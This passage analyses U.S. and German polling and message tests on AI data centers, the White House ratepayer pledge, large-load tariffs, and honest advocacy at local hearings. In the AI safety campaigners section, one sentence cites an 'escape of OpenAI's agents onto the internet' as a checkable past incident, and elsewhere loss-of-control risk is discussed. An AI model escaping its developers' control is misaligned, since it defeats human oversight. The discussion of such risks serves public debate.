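Reading figures for water and electricity may have raised opposition in Caltech's survey, with or without a comparison. A month earlier, YouGov had found only 32% opposed in Ansolabehere's survey, which didn't begin with such figures. But the two surveys also differed in their questions and samples, and Caltech didn't include a group that read no figures, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to the figures.

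### Clean power and the sponsor's interest

In April 2026, 35% of voters supported a data center in their community and 44% opposed one, for net support of −9 points. Net support was +31 when the question described a data center powered by clean energy instead of fossil fuels. These results come from Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a survey of 1,003 registered voters, plus extra interviews with some groups, for the advocacy organization Climate Power. The 40-point change could come from only 20 in every 100 voters switching sides, because each percentage point of voters who move from opposition to support adds two points to net support.

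Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced for the climate coalition America Is All In, reports a similar result. A nearby AI data center powered mainly by wind or solar had 53% support and 28% opposition, while one powered by coal or gas had 31% support and 47% opposition.

In Milltown's results, by contrast, a promise to buy renewable energy to match the electricity used was the least convincing pledge StrategyCorp lists. 41% found it convincing, compared with 60% for a promise to pay all of the project's energy and infrastructure costs. Each sponsor got a result it could use, since the climate groups want more clean power and Milltown's clients want to know the cheapest way to win approval.

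Both results could still be right. The climate groups asked people to imagine a data center without fossil fuels, which would mean cleaner air if the power plant were nearby. Buying renewable energy to match a data center's electricity use doesn't necessarily change which power plants run nearby. Both surveys also described a better project rather than a better argument for the same one. A developer could get the benefit only by building the better project, and only if residents believed the promise.

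Sponsors with opposing interests agree that utility bills matter. *CAP Message Testing on Utilities Prices and Data Centers*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, found that messages worked best when they focused on relief from high energy costs, regulation of utilities, and making data centers pay their fair share. Blue Rose Research repeatedly showed people two concerns about data centers and asked which was worse. People chose higher utility bills in 64% of the comparisons that included them, and approval without meaningful input from residents in 58%. An average concern would be chosen half the time, so the 64% is not the share of Americans who put bills first.

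### Who runs the data center, and what people would accept

Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, ran two kinds of experiment in Germany. In one, they drew some people's attention to digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own computing, before asking about data centers. This raised support only marginally. In the other, a conjoint experiment, people judged invented projects with randomly varied features, such as the operator, the energy source and the effect on electricity prices. Averaging over many choices shows how much each feature affects their judgments.

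People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. The operator's origin had a large effect even compared with substantial increases in electricity prices or different energy sources. Telling people who would run the data center changed their views far more than telling them that sovereignty matters, which did little. Many of them probably cared about foreign control already and needed a fact about the project more than an argument. The result may not apply to the United States, where most of the companies are American.

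An offer of money also changes the project. The 2,642 non-supporters in the UVA National Security Institute's survey wanted a median rebate of $10,000, but the median rose with income. It was $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 a year, $25,000 for those earning up to $150,000, and $50,000 for those earning more.

These non-supporters were about 82% of the sample. If half of them accepted $10,000 and everyone who already supported a data center still did, support would reach about 59%. The institute estimates this would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. The survey measured what people say a project would have to pay, but not whether any argument would lower that amount.

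### The word "AI"

Calling a building an AI data center seems to affect public support less than comparisons between separate polls suggest. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research (2026) tested two descriptions of data centers. One mentioned AI, and the other said only that they store information and process data. When the description mentioned AI, 35% of respondents supported building data centers in the United States and 55% opposed it. Across both versions, roughly 36% supported it and 53% opposed it, so if the two groups were the same size, the version without AI got about 37% support and 51% opposition.

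A difference of two to four points is far smaller than the 15-point gap between the Ipsos and Harvard surveys, so most of that gap must have had other causes. It is also small compared with the fall in national support in Change Research's own polls, from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026. However, many people now probably think of AI when they hear "data center", so leaving out the word "AI" may not stop them from thinking of it.

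In Clark and Halsey's Caltech survey, moderate and heavy users of AI were about 20% more supportive of a local data center than other people. The Annenberg survey the following summer found hardly any difference in opposition between heavy users and non-users. Attitudes may have changed in between, or the Caltech questions may have drawn more attention to AI by describing a data center used to train it. The Caltech result is a reason not to dismiss AI's role altogether, and it makes the weak link between AI use and opposition in the Annenberg survey less certain than it looks on its own.

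### How a complaint about energy affects views of AI

The most carefully controlled of these experiments, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), tested messages about AI and the environment. Americans read one of four short texts or, in the control group, none. Two texts described how AI could save energy and monitor the environment, and two described its heavy electricity use and carbon emissions. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. The three economists registered their main hypotheses in advance, and a Canadian public research council partly funded the work. The final sample was 2,142 people, after the economists excluded inattentive participants.

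| What people rated | Change after a negative text | Change after a positive text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's effect on humanity in general | −10.5 | +1.8 (could be chance) |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 (could be chance) |
| Plans to use AI in future | −9.3 | −0.6 (could be chance) |

The scales for the environment and for regulation ran from −100 to 100. A few sentences shifted beliefs about the environment by about 15% of the scale, but support for regulation by less than 3%. That support was already fairly high, averaging 41.7 in the control group, so it had less room to rise. People can also learn that AI uses more energy than they thought without changing their minds about what governments should do.

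People who read about energy and emissions became gloomier about humanity's future and about AI in general, which suggests that reading about a present harm can increase broader concern. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction didn't make people less concerned about present harms. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison. Their positive text was mostly about saving energy in buildings, while the negative one was about AI more generally, so the negative text may have given people more reason to think about AI as a whole. Neither text was about a particular data center or its neighbors.

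### Warnings about AI itself

Blue Rose Research came closest to comparing how different warnings affect the general public. It tested messages that a candidate for governor might use and reported how many percentage points of support each one added.

| Message | Added support |
|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make important decisions about health, jobs and legal rights | +1.9 points |
| Protect families from AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 |
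| Protect artists and writers from AI companies that copy their work | +1.3 |
| Put children's safety first | +1.3 |
| Stand up to Trump and "Big Tech Billionaires" over data centers that raise bills and pollute | +0.6 |
| A Democratic governor opposes data centers that shift costs onto communities | +0.6 |

All of these effects are small, and differences of about a point could easily be due to chance. The message about human decisions comes closest to a warning about losing control of AI, but it concerns things that can already happen, such as an insurer's software refusing a claim. Blue Rose's published list has no message about extinction or mass unemployment.

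The two messages about data centers did worst among these six, even though bills are a common complaint. But both also attacked Big Tech, and one attacked Trump by name, which would have put off some voters who agreed about the bills. Blue Rose counts them among messages about "abstract concepts like fairness and corruption", although both mention costs that a household could check. The test measured support for a candidate, so it can't show whether either message would make people less willing to accept a data center.

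Warnings about superintelligence may change few beliefs, because most Americans already share the worry. In another Blue Rose Research survey, of 8,559 people in January 2026, 69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and only 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. But when Blue Rose asked people to choose between issues, AI ranked 30th of 40 in importance, though it was rising faster than any other issue. Campaigners probably need to make people care enough to vote or write to a legislator more than they need to persuade them that superintelligence is dangerous. A survey that asks only about concern would not measure whether people care that much.

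Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction only slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* tested a longer form of persuasion, a Harvard book talk, and asked attendees how likely a catastrophe was and how high a priority preventing one should be. But the attendees chose to come, so they are a poor guide to how the public would respond.

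Experts may be even harder to move. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers with support from an AI safety fellowship. He randomly gave each of them one of four texts:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right aims
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a broad warning about new technologies
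- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very rapid progress in AI
- a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, as a comparison without superintelligence or extinction in it

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On average, they became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but its effect wasn't measurably larger than that of the other texts.

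Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a real shift of half a point on its five-point scale. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't take part. He suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism, because the least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety research. That would be a reason to expect the texts to work, but they mostly didn't. A short excerpt may be too little to teach the ideas, or experts who doubt the danger may see no reason to study AI safety.

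### From a survey to a public hearing

A survey is one of the easiest places to persuade people, because they read a statement that nobody challenges and give their opinion seconds later. In a 2006 field experiment in Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues found that television advertisements clearly raised support for the governor, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported in 2007 that when people heard strong arguments on both sides, the effects tended to cancel out. A developer who talks about recycled water at a hearing will probably hear from an opponent a few minutes later.

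Messages also come from a different speaker at a hearing than in a survey. The Rainey Center asked whether "knowing this information" about water changed people's views, which presented the information as true. At a hearing, the same information comes from a company that wants a permit. Global Strategy Group asked whom voters trusted to look out for them when companies build data centers. Local elected officials had a net score of +11, technology companies −18 and AI companies −27. The Virginia experiment that Cole described and Third Way's focus group found similar distrust of data center developers and of Sam Altman.

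Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger hardly mattered, but they compared a scientist with a journalist, neither of whom would profit from a data center. Comparing an independent engineer with the developer's spokesperson would better show whether the messenger matters at a hearing.

StrategyCorp gives an example from Hamilton, Ontario, where 1,200 public comments and a petition with 6,000 signatures helped defeat a planning application. The developer promised a closed-loop water system, but StrategyCorp says the promise came after distrust had hardened, and concludes that developers should make such promises earlier. The firm may be right, but it sells the communications campaigns it recommends, and nobody knows whether Hamilton residents would have believed the promise a year earlier.

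People who attend hearings also differ from average survey respondents. One in five voters in Global Strategy Group's survey had heard nothing about data centers and didn't know where the nearest one was. These voters may be easy to persuade, but they are unlikely to attend a zoning board hearing. In rural counties with a disputed project, views of data centers were a net −12, compared with +4 nationwide. Clean power still won over a majority there, but support remained lower than elsewhere.

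Developers would have needed to persuade many more voters to win the data center ballot questions of November 2026. In the 42 questions that *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) lists, the side that wanted restrictions won a median of 77.2% of the vote and never less than 60.1%. If Milltown's best message had moved 11.4% of voters to the developers' side, it would have changed the result in the closest contest, but the restrictive side would still have won about 66% in a typical one. Opponents chose where many of these votes took place, so developers might need to persuade fewer people elsewhere.

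Messages aimed at one party may not help much either. The Rainey Center recommends arguments about competition with China mainly for Republicans, because Republicans divide evenly when asked to choose between building at home and protecting local resources. But in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, 79.7% of voters backed restrictions on data centers. In Granville, Ohio, which voted for Kamala Harris, a similar share, 82.4%, did.

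### An experiment to compare the two arguments

A researcher could compare the two kinds of argument by giving every participant the same description of a proposed data center, including its size, jobs, taxes, and water and power use. She would then randomly assign each participant to read an argument about household bills, a warning about losing control of superintelligence, both, or an unrelated text. Afterwards, she would ask all of them whether they opposed the data center.

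Call the share opposed in each group *L* for the local argument, *S* for superintelligence, *B* for both and *C* for the control group. The local argument alone adds *L* − *C*, and the warning alone adds *S* − *C*. To find out whether one argument weakens the other, she would calculate

(*B* − *S*) − (*L* − *C*)

This compares the local argument's effect on people who have read the warning with its effect on people who haven't. Suppose opposition is 50% in the control group, 60% after the local argument and 54% after the warning.

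| Opposition after both texts | Result of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | −7 points | The arguments get in each other's way |
| 64% | 0 | Each works as well as it does alone |
| 70% | +6 points | They reinforce each other |

She would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,300 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Detecting a five-point interaction, the quantity in the formula, would take about twice as many. Detecting a two-point effect, about the size of Blue Rose's largest, would take nearly 10,000 people per group. Asking people about the data center before and after they read could more than halve these numbers, because it removes much of the variation between people. The UVA National Security Institute used that design when it randomly assigned people to four conditions to test which community investments they would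 prefer.

She should also write several texts of each kind, because with only one of each, a difference in results could come from the quality of the writing rather than the arguments. The texts should be equally well supported. It would be unfair to compare a careful account of PJM's capacity charges with a claim that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, or a careful warning about AI with the false claim that bills near data centers have risen by 267%.

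Randomly varying the speaker would show whether a neighbor, an engineer or an AI executive is more convincing. A researcher could ask the same questions a month later to see whether the effects last. She should also ask about laws on AI models and invite people to send a real comment to their council or legislator. The local argument might do more to turn people against the data center, while the superintelligence warning might do more to win support for testing AI models before release. A version for supporters of construction could compare the promise of lower property taxes with the promise of a cure for cancer.

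## What does the evidence ask of advocates on each side?

The evidence mostly gives advocates on both sides reason to make claims that others can check, and to take each claim to a body that can act on it. Beyond that, what they should say depends on what they want. A developer seeking a permit and a neighbor trying to block it will use the same facts differently.

A message can also work without being honest. The Rainey Center's most successful argument was partly inaccurate, and the false claim that bills near data centers rose by 267% spread widely. Speakers sometimes have to choose between an accurate message and an effective one, and survey results can't settle which to choose.

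### The White House pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. In the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, President Trump announced that the companies "guarantee" their data centers won't increase household electricity costs. The same paragraph says they will "voluntarily negotiate" the rates meant to achieve this. Unlike most guarantees, this one gives households no remedy if their bills go up.

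The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page lists five commitments by companies: to build or buy new power for their data centers, to pay for new power lines and other upgrades, to pay for all of this whether or not they use the electricity, to invest in local jobs, and to share their backup generators when the grid is short. The promise to pay regardless of use may matter most to households, because otherwise they could have to pay for a data center that never opens.

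Trump extended the pledge to governors, utilities and developers in July. He told them to convince their communities and said, "You can't fight it. You have to go with it," as Boak and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. He also promised that electricity bills would fall.

The pledge has no audits, penalties or agreed method for deciding whether a company has paid enough, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* quotes Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, as saying the pledge "does nothing to help consumers", because states control electricity rates. Lowe (2026) reports in *Critics call Meta’s ratepayer protection pledge a ‘meaningless piece of paper’*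 that critics in Louisiana made a similar objection to Meta's promise.

The state commissions that approve power rates have not signed, although the White House replies that everyone who sets power prices now has. Its more than 300 signatories are governors, technology companies, utilities and developers. Many governors appoint their state's commissioners, but the commissioners still have to decide each case on the evidence presented to them.

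Congress hasn't closed the gap. The House passed a ratepayer protection bill in September, but analysts thought the Senate was unlikely to act before the midterms (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Travis Fisher points out in the Cato Institute's *Data center ratepayer measures lack enforcement, Cato energy expert says* that the bill would require state regulators to consider a standard but not to adopt it.

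### Turning a promise into an obligation

North Carolina shows how a voluntary promise could become binding. Duke Energy, the state's largest electric utility, signed the pledge on July 23. That day the governor and the attorney general, Jeff Jackson, asked the company to put the same promise before the state utilities commission, according to *NC leaders push Duke Energy* (McLaughlin, 2026). Jackson said a promise in Washington doesn't lower power bills in North Carolina. He and the governor wanted a large-load tariff, a set of rates and conditions for very large customers that becomes enforceable once the commission approves it.

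These tariffs are spreading. Power Magazine reported that by November 2025 researchers had counted 66 tariffs and similar rules in 34 states, and regulators had approved 36 of them. Some require a minimum monthly payment and a deposit in case the customer leaves. State law can still be an obstacle, and the R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier* recommends letting business customers choose their own electricity supplier. Utilities' profit model is another complication, according to *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026).

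Even a well-written tariff would not fully protect other customers in the mid-Atlantic states. PJM's rules don't allow anyone to charge data centers for the rise they cause in capacity prices, because all customers in a zone pay the same price. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists puts the cost of meeting the new demand there at up to $9 billion a year. *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the protections adopted so far as half-measures.

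Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* addresses this gap more directly than the White House pledge, which Anthropic didn't sign in March. The company promised to estimate how much its demand raises prices and to cover the difference until new power plants open. But it didn't explain how the money would reach households, and it was still "exploring" what to do about computing capacity it leases from other companies.

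| Promise | What would make it binding | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for new lines and power plants, used or not | A tariff or contract with minimum payments and a deposit | State utility commission |
| Keep capacity auctions from raising bills | A change in the market's rules | PJM and its federal regulator |
| Limit water use or noise | A permit or agreement that requires measurement and sets a penalty | City, county or water utility |
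| Create a certain number of permanent jobs | A tax agreement that takes the money back if the jobs don't appear | The government that gave up the tax |
| Provide free Wi-Fi to residents | A signed contract | A court |
| Beat China or cure a disease | Nothing a town could write | Nobody |

The developer HostDime offered free home Wi-Fi to residents of Eatonville, Florida, and is now going back on the offer, according to Planetizen's *A data center developer is going back on its promises* (2026). A developer who wants approval can set itself apart by putting its promises in a signed agreement before the vote.

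Some company promises are easier to check than others. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would reject local property tax breaks, GeekWire reported. Anyone can check this because a tax break normally needs a public vote. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft also promises to improve "water-use intensity" by 40% by 2030. Intensity is roughly the water used per unit of electricity the computers consume, so if their electricity use doubled by then, total water use would still rise by 20%. Microsoft promised to publish water use for each region, but a town with one data center needs the figure for that building.

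Offering residents money can also backfire. When a developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, promised residents $10,000 checks, some residents called the offer a bribe (Leong, 2026, *AI Data Center Developer Promises $10K Checks To Residents*). Non-supporters in the University of Virginia's survey also named a median of $10,000, but people may feel differently about that sum when it comes as a tax rebate their own government negotiated.

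### Cures and China as answers to a question about a bill

Industry leaders often describe AI's effects in ways that frighten the people they hope to persuade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic once described a possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year, but a fifth of people have no job. Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, thinks the public heard a chief executive predicting mass unemployment while his company made money. In *Why Silicon Valley's Data Center Message Is All Wrong*, he recommends offering residents a fair local deal before bringing up China.

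*How to Rebrand Data Centers*, a newsletter essay by a supporter of the industry, gives similar advice. Its author is excited about medical miracles and worried about foreign rivals, but would talk to residents about jobs and taxes. The surveys and message tests mostly support this advice. Microsoft has also rejected the argument that AI's benefits justify higher bills, calling it "unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to pay.

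The race with China may be a good reason for the country to build data centers, but it doesn't explain why a particular family should pay for one. Citing the race can also sound like a threat. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema warned residents of Chandler, Arizona, that Washington might force a data center on them anyway, and the council then rejected the project 7–0. One vote can't show that the warning backfired, but Sinema was telling people who wanted a say that they might not get one. Trump's "You can't fight it" could backfire for the same reason.

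Leaving out AI can also mislead people. The White House page lists 911 call centers, air traffic control and Netflix among the things that depend on data centers. These services do depend on data centers in general, but a developer who used the list to describe a campus built to train AI models would mislead residents about what they were being asked to accept. A developer can answer the question about the bill first and still say what the building is for.

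Claims about local benefits need checking too. *How to Rebrand Data Centers* points out that Loudoun County, Virginia, cut its property tax rate by 30% between 2016 and 2025, from $1.145 to $0.805 per $100 of assessed value, and that the county credits data centers. Home values rose a lot over those years, so the typical homeowner's bill fell by much less, if it fell at all. An official in another county who cites Loudoun should quote the change in actual bills.

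### Local opponents

National groups that support local opponents often mix strong cases with weak ones. Food & Water Watch's *The People Have Spoken* (2026) describes data centers as "a leech on neighbors" that take people's drinking water and raise their bills. It also mentions xAI's unpermitted turbines in Memphis and the council members who lost their seats in Festus, Missouri. The turbines and the election results are documented. The drinking water claim is true in a few places but badly wrong for the country as a whole.

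The best evidence for opponents who want to stop or change a project is documentary, such as a dated non-disclosure agreement, a missing air permit, or a utility filing that assigns costs to households. They can use this evidence without winning an argument about AI.

Opponents don't seem to have lost much public support by exaggerating so far, since opposition kept rising while the inflated figures circulated. Exaggeration is more likely to hurt them in a rate case or a permit appeal, where the 267% figure would be useless because the other side's lawyers can question whoever presents it.

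False figures also give defenders a reason to dismiss everything else, and may make readers less likely to notice the defenders' own errors. City Journal ridicules a claim that the heat from a planned campus in Utah would equal 23 nuclear bombs a day, then calls nearly all of the outrage over energy, land and water "demonstrable hype, if not dishonest". The article also argues that giant data centers can't have raised electricity rates because most of them aren't running yet. That is wrong in PJM, where customers have already paid, through auctions, for data centers that nobody has built.

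Residents who rely on a wrong number can also win a concession that doesn't help them. If a town has plenty of water but an overloaded grid, residents who campaign mainly about water could end up with a sealed cooling system that uses more electricity and strains the grid further.

People who would oppose a data center whatever the developer offered have a reason to say so. If they object only to its turbines and the developer agrees to remove them, the council will think it has dealt with their objection.

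### AI safety campaigners

At a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, one sign read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH" and another complained about companies that weren't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Few people at a county meeting would understand the second sign, a joke about the reason OpenAI's board gave for firing Sam Altman in 2023.

John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public that AI could cause human extinction, wants campaigners to take "side roads" by working with people who worry about their children or about data centers. Alex McCoy of Humans First also argues that people will come to protests over jobs, surveillance and data centers, but not over extinction. The policy researcher Anton Leicht fears that the resulting laws would leave out extinction. Extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in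 a 2025 poll that Transformer cites. McCoy's side can cite the poll to argue that the issue needs allies, and Leicht's side can cite it to argue that those allies would soon forget the issue.

Joining such an alliance is a strategic choice, but honesty limits what a campaigner can say in one. She can complain about turbines if she thinks they are a problem. But her listeners would feel deceived if they learned that she would drop the complaint once it stopped being useful, or that she would fight just as hard without the turbines. She can avoid this by telling them her main reason for opposing the campus.

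Explaining the risk itself is harder, because nobody can calculate it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and reported in 2024 that the median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record. These estimates came before the mathematical results of 2026, so they may be out of date.

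A campaigner who announces a 17% chance of extinction, or calls it certain, is pretending to know more than anyone does. Campaigners could accurately say that informed people give estimates from well under 1% to well over 10%, and that even the lower figures would be alarming for a new kind of power plant. Admitting uncertainty probably reduces trust less than campaigners fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported that giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced people's trust only slightly. They tested facts such as unemployment figures, though, and people may respond differently to a forecast about extinction.

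Campaigners can also describe past incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents onto the internet. These don't prove that AI will kill anyone, but listeners can check them, and they lead naturally to a request for outside testing.

Violent language can quickly end a campaigner's usefulness. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the labs. He later said he regretted the wording.

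### Present-harms critics

The technology writer Brian Merchant groups data centers with Flock's surveillance cameras and Meta's AI glasses as targets of the same public anger. In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (2026), he argues that the industry is in denial and decided not to change much after the spring protests. That is a little unfair, because companies have changed what they promise about bills and water, though Merchant could answer that these promises don't amount to much change because they can't be enforced.

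Merchant's complaints about cameras and glasses apply even if AI works well, because a surveillance network that works perfectly is worse for someone who objects to surveillance. Critics who argue that AI is useless have a weaker position, and people who find it useful at work may stop listening to them. A critic can accept that AI is powerful and still ask who controls it, who pays for it, and who loses a job because of it.

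Even complaints about errors can remain valid as the technology improves if critics aim them at how people use the system. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a faulty face match, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that officers could no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone. The city would still need that rule with much better software. If a system wrongly matches only one photograph in a million, a search of 10 million photographs will produce about ten innocent people. Police could still arrest those people, but a critic who had said only that face recognition doesn't work would have no argument left at that error rate.

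The same approach helps with data centers. If the computers turn out to be doing medical research, the complaint "They want our water for a chatbot" fails, but "They want our water and won't say how much" still holds.

### Journalists

Journalists choose which figures readers see and in what context, and a story based on only one side's press release can mislead them. In North Carolina, Duke described a proposed settlement as an average increase of 3.7% a year, while the attorney general's office said households would pay about 9.5% more over two years. Duke's figure compounds to about 7.5% over two years, and the remaining difference arises because its average includes industrial customers. McLaughlin reported both figures and explained the difference.

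Journalists can also leave out a time period, as the Tucson letter writer did. Power Magazine wrote that the cooling systems at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, "consume roughly half the water the city uses in a single day", without saying whether they use that much every day or over a longer period.

A reasonable calculation can also mislead. The figure of 23 nuclear bombs presumably refers to heat that a very large campus and its power plants could give off. But the Utah site covers 40,000 acres, and the sunlight falling on it carries the energy of roughly 45 Hiroshima bombs on an average day.

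Claims of large savings need the same scrutiny as claims of large harms. A Meta executive said at the White House that the company's Louisiana operations had reduced costs for the state's ratepayers by an estimated $650 million over 15 years. Meta's campus there isn't finished, so most of that figure must be a forecast. Shared equally among Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, the savings come to about $3 a month per customer.

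*How to Rebrand Data Centers* warns that repeating a false claim reinforces it, even when the aim is to debunk it. Researchers once took this worry seriously, but in 2020 Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found little evidence that corrections spread the claims they correct. False figures can also spread when no one corrects them. For example, the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania has published the claim that electricity prices rose by as much as 267% in states such as Virginia, although Virginia's prices rose at about the average rate.

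Local reporters can do the most good before a vote. When the developer of a $14.5 billion project in Alabama suggested that residents' concerns came from misinformation, *Fact-Checking Claims About a Proposed Hyperscale Data Center* (Hedgepeth and Isom, 2025) examined the claims about the project. Checking claims serves readers better than quoting one angry resident and one spokesperson.

### A hearing on a 500-megawatt campus

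*Proposed Auburndale data center draws scrutiny over power demand* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that hundreds of people packed a workshop in Auburndale, Florida, in November 2026 to question developers about the project's power and water use. At a similar hearing, a county board might hear from four people about a 500-megawatt campus that would use as much electricity as about 440,000 homes.

| Statement | The claim in it | Evidence that would settle it | Who could act |
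|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: "This campus will help cure Alzheimer's." | Computing at this site will bring a treatment sooner | The tenant's plans, the share of computing for medicine, and whether computing is what holds research back | Nobody at the county; drug regulators judge treatments |
| Resident: "It will double my electric bill." | Households will pay 100% more because of the campus | The utility's cost filing and its contract with the developer | State utility commission |
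| Campaigner: "This building could kill us all." | Someone will train dangerous AI here, and it could escape control | The tenant's plans and outside tests of its models, though no test could settle the chance of extinction | Congress or the state legislature |
| Official: "We're getting 2,000 jobs." | The campus will employ 2,000 local people for years | Payrolls at similar campuses and the terms of the tax agreement | The county board |

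The developer could say, "We expect our tenant to use most of this campus to run AI for paying customers. Some of them do medical research, but I can't promise you a cure. We will give the state medical school 2% of the computing for ten years, and you can put that in our agreement." This is honest only if the company means it, and the commitment would be expensive, since 2% is 10 megawatts. The offer doesn't answer the resident's question, so the developer should also bring the utility contract.

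Suppose the utility's filing shows that the campus would add a total of $30 million a year to the bills of 500,000 other households. A resident could say, "This will cost my family about $5 a month. Why should we pay it, and what would we pay if the campus closed early?" The board can't set electricity rates, but it could delay its vote until the commission has ruled on the contract, and in many states it could ask to take part in the case. If nobody has published the filing, the resident could accurately say, "I don't know what this will do to my bill, and you're about to vote," and the board would find that very hard to answer.

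The campaigner has to admit that the board can't prevent the loss of control over AI that she fears. She might say, "I'd be here even if this campus used no water. Many AI researchers think there's a real chance that we lose control of this technology, and nobody knows how large that chance is. Please ask the developer whether the tenant will train its most advanced models here, and write to our legislators in support of outside testing." A board can do both things in an evening. The developer may not know, or the tenant may change its plans, so she should ask for notice of any change.

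The official's 2,000 jobs turn out to be 1,900 temporary construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. In return, the county would give up $12 million a year in taxes for ten years, or $1.2 million for each permanent job. That is a lot to give up for the jobs alone, but the county could still come out well ahead if the campus would pay $20 million a year in other taxes and cost the county little in services. In that case, jobs are the wrong argument for the deal, and the official could instead say, "This is a tax deal more than a jobs deal. We expect $20 million a year for schools and roads, and if the company pays less, it has to make up the difference."

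Nobody has tested whether these versions would persuade more people than the originals. The resident's is probably somewhat less persuasive, because $5 a month is much less frightening than a doubled bill. A reporter looking for a headline would still choose the campaigner's first version. The official's new version might persuade more people, but it also gives his opponents a figure to dispute.
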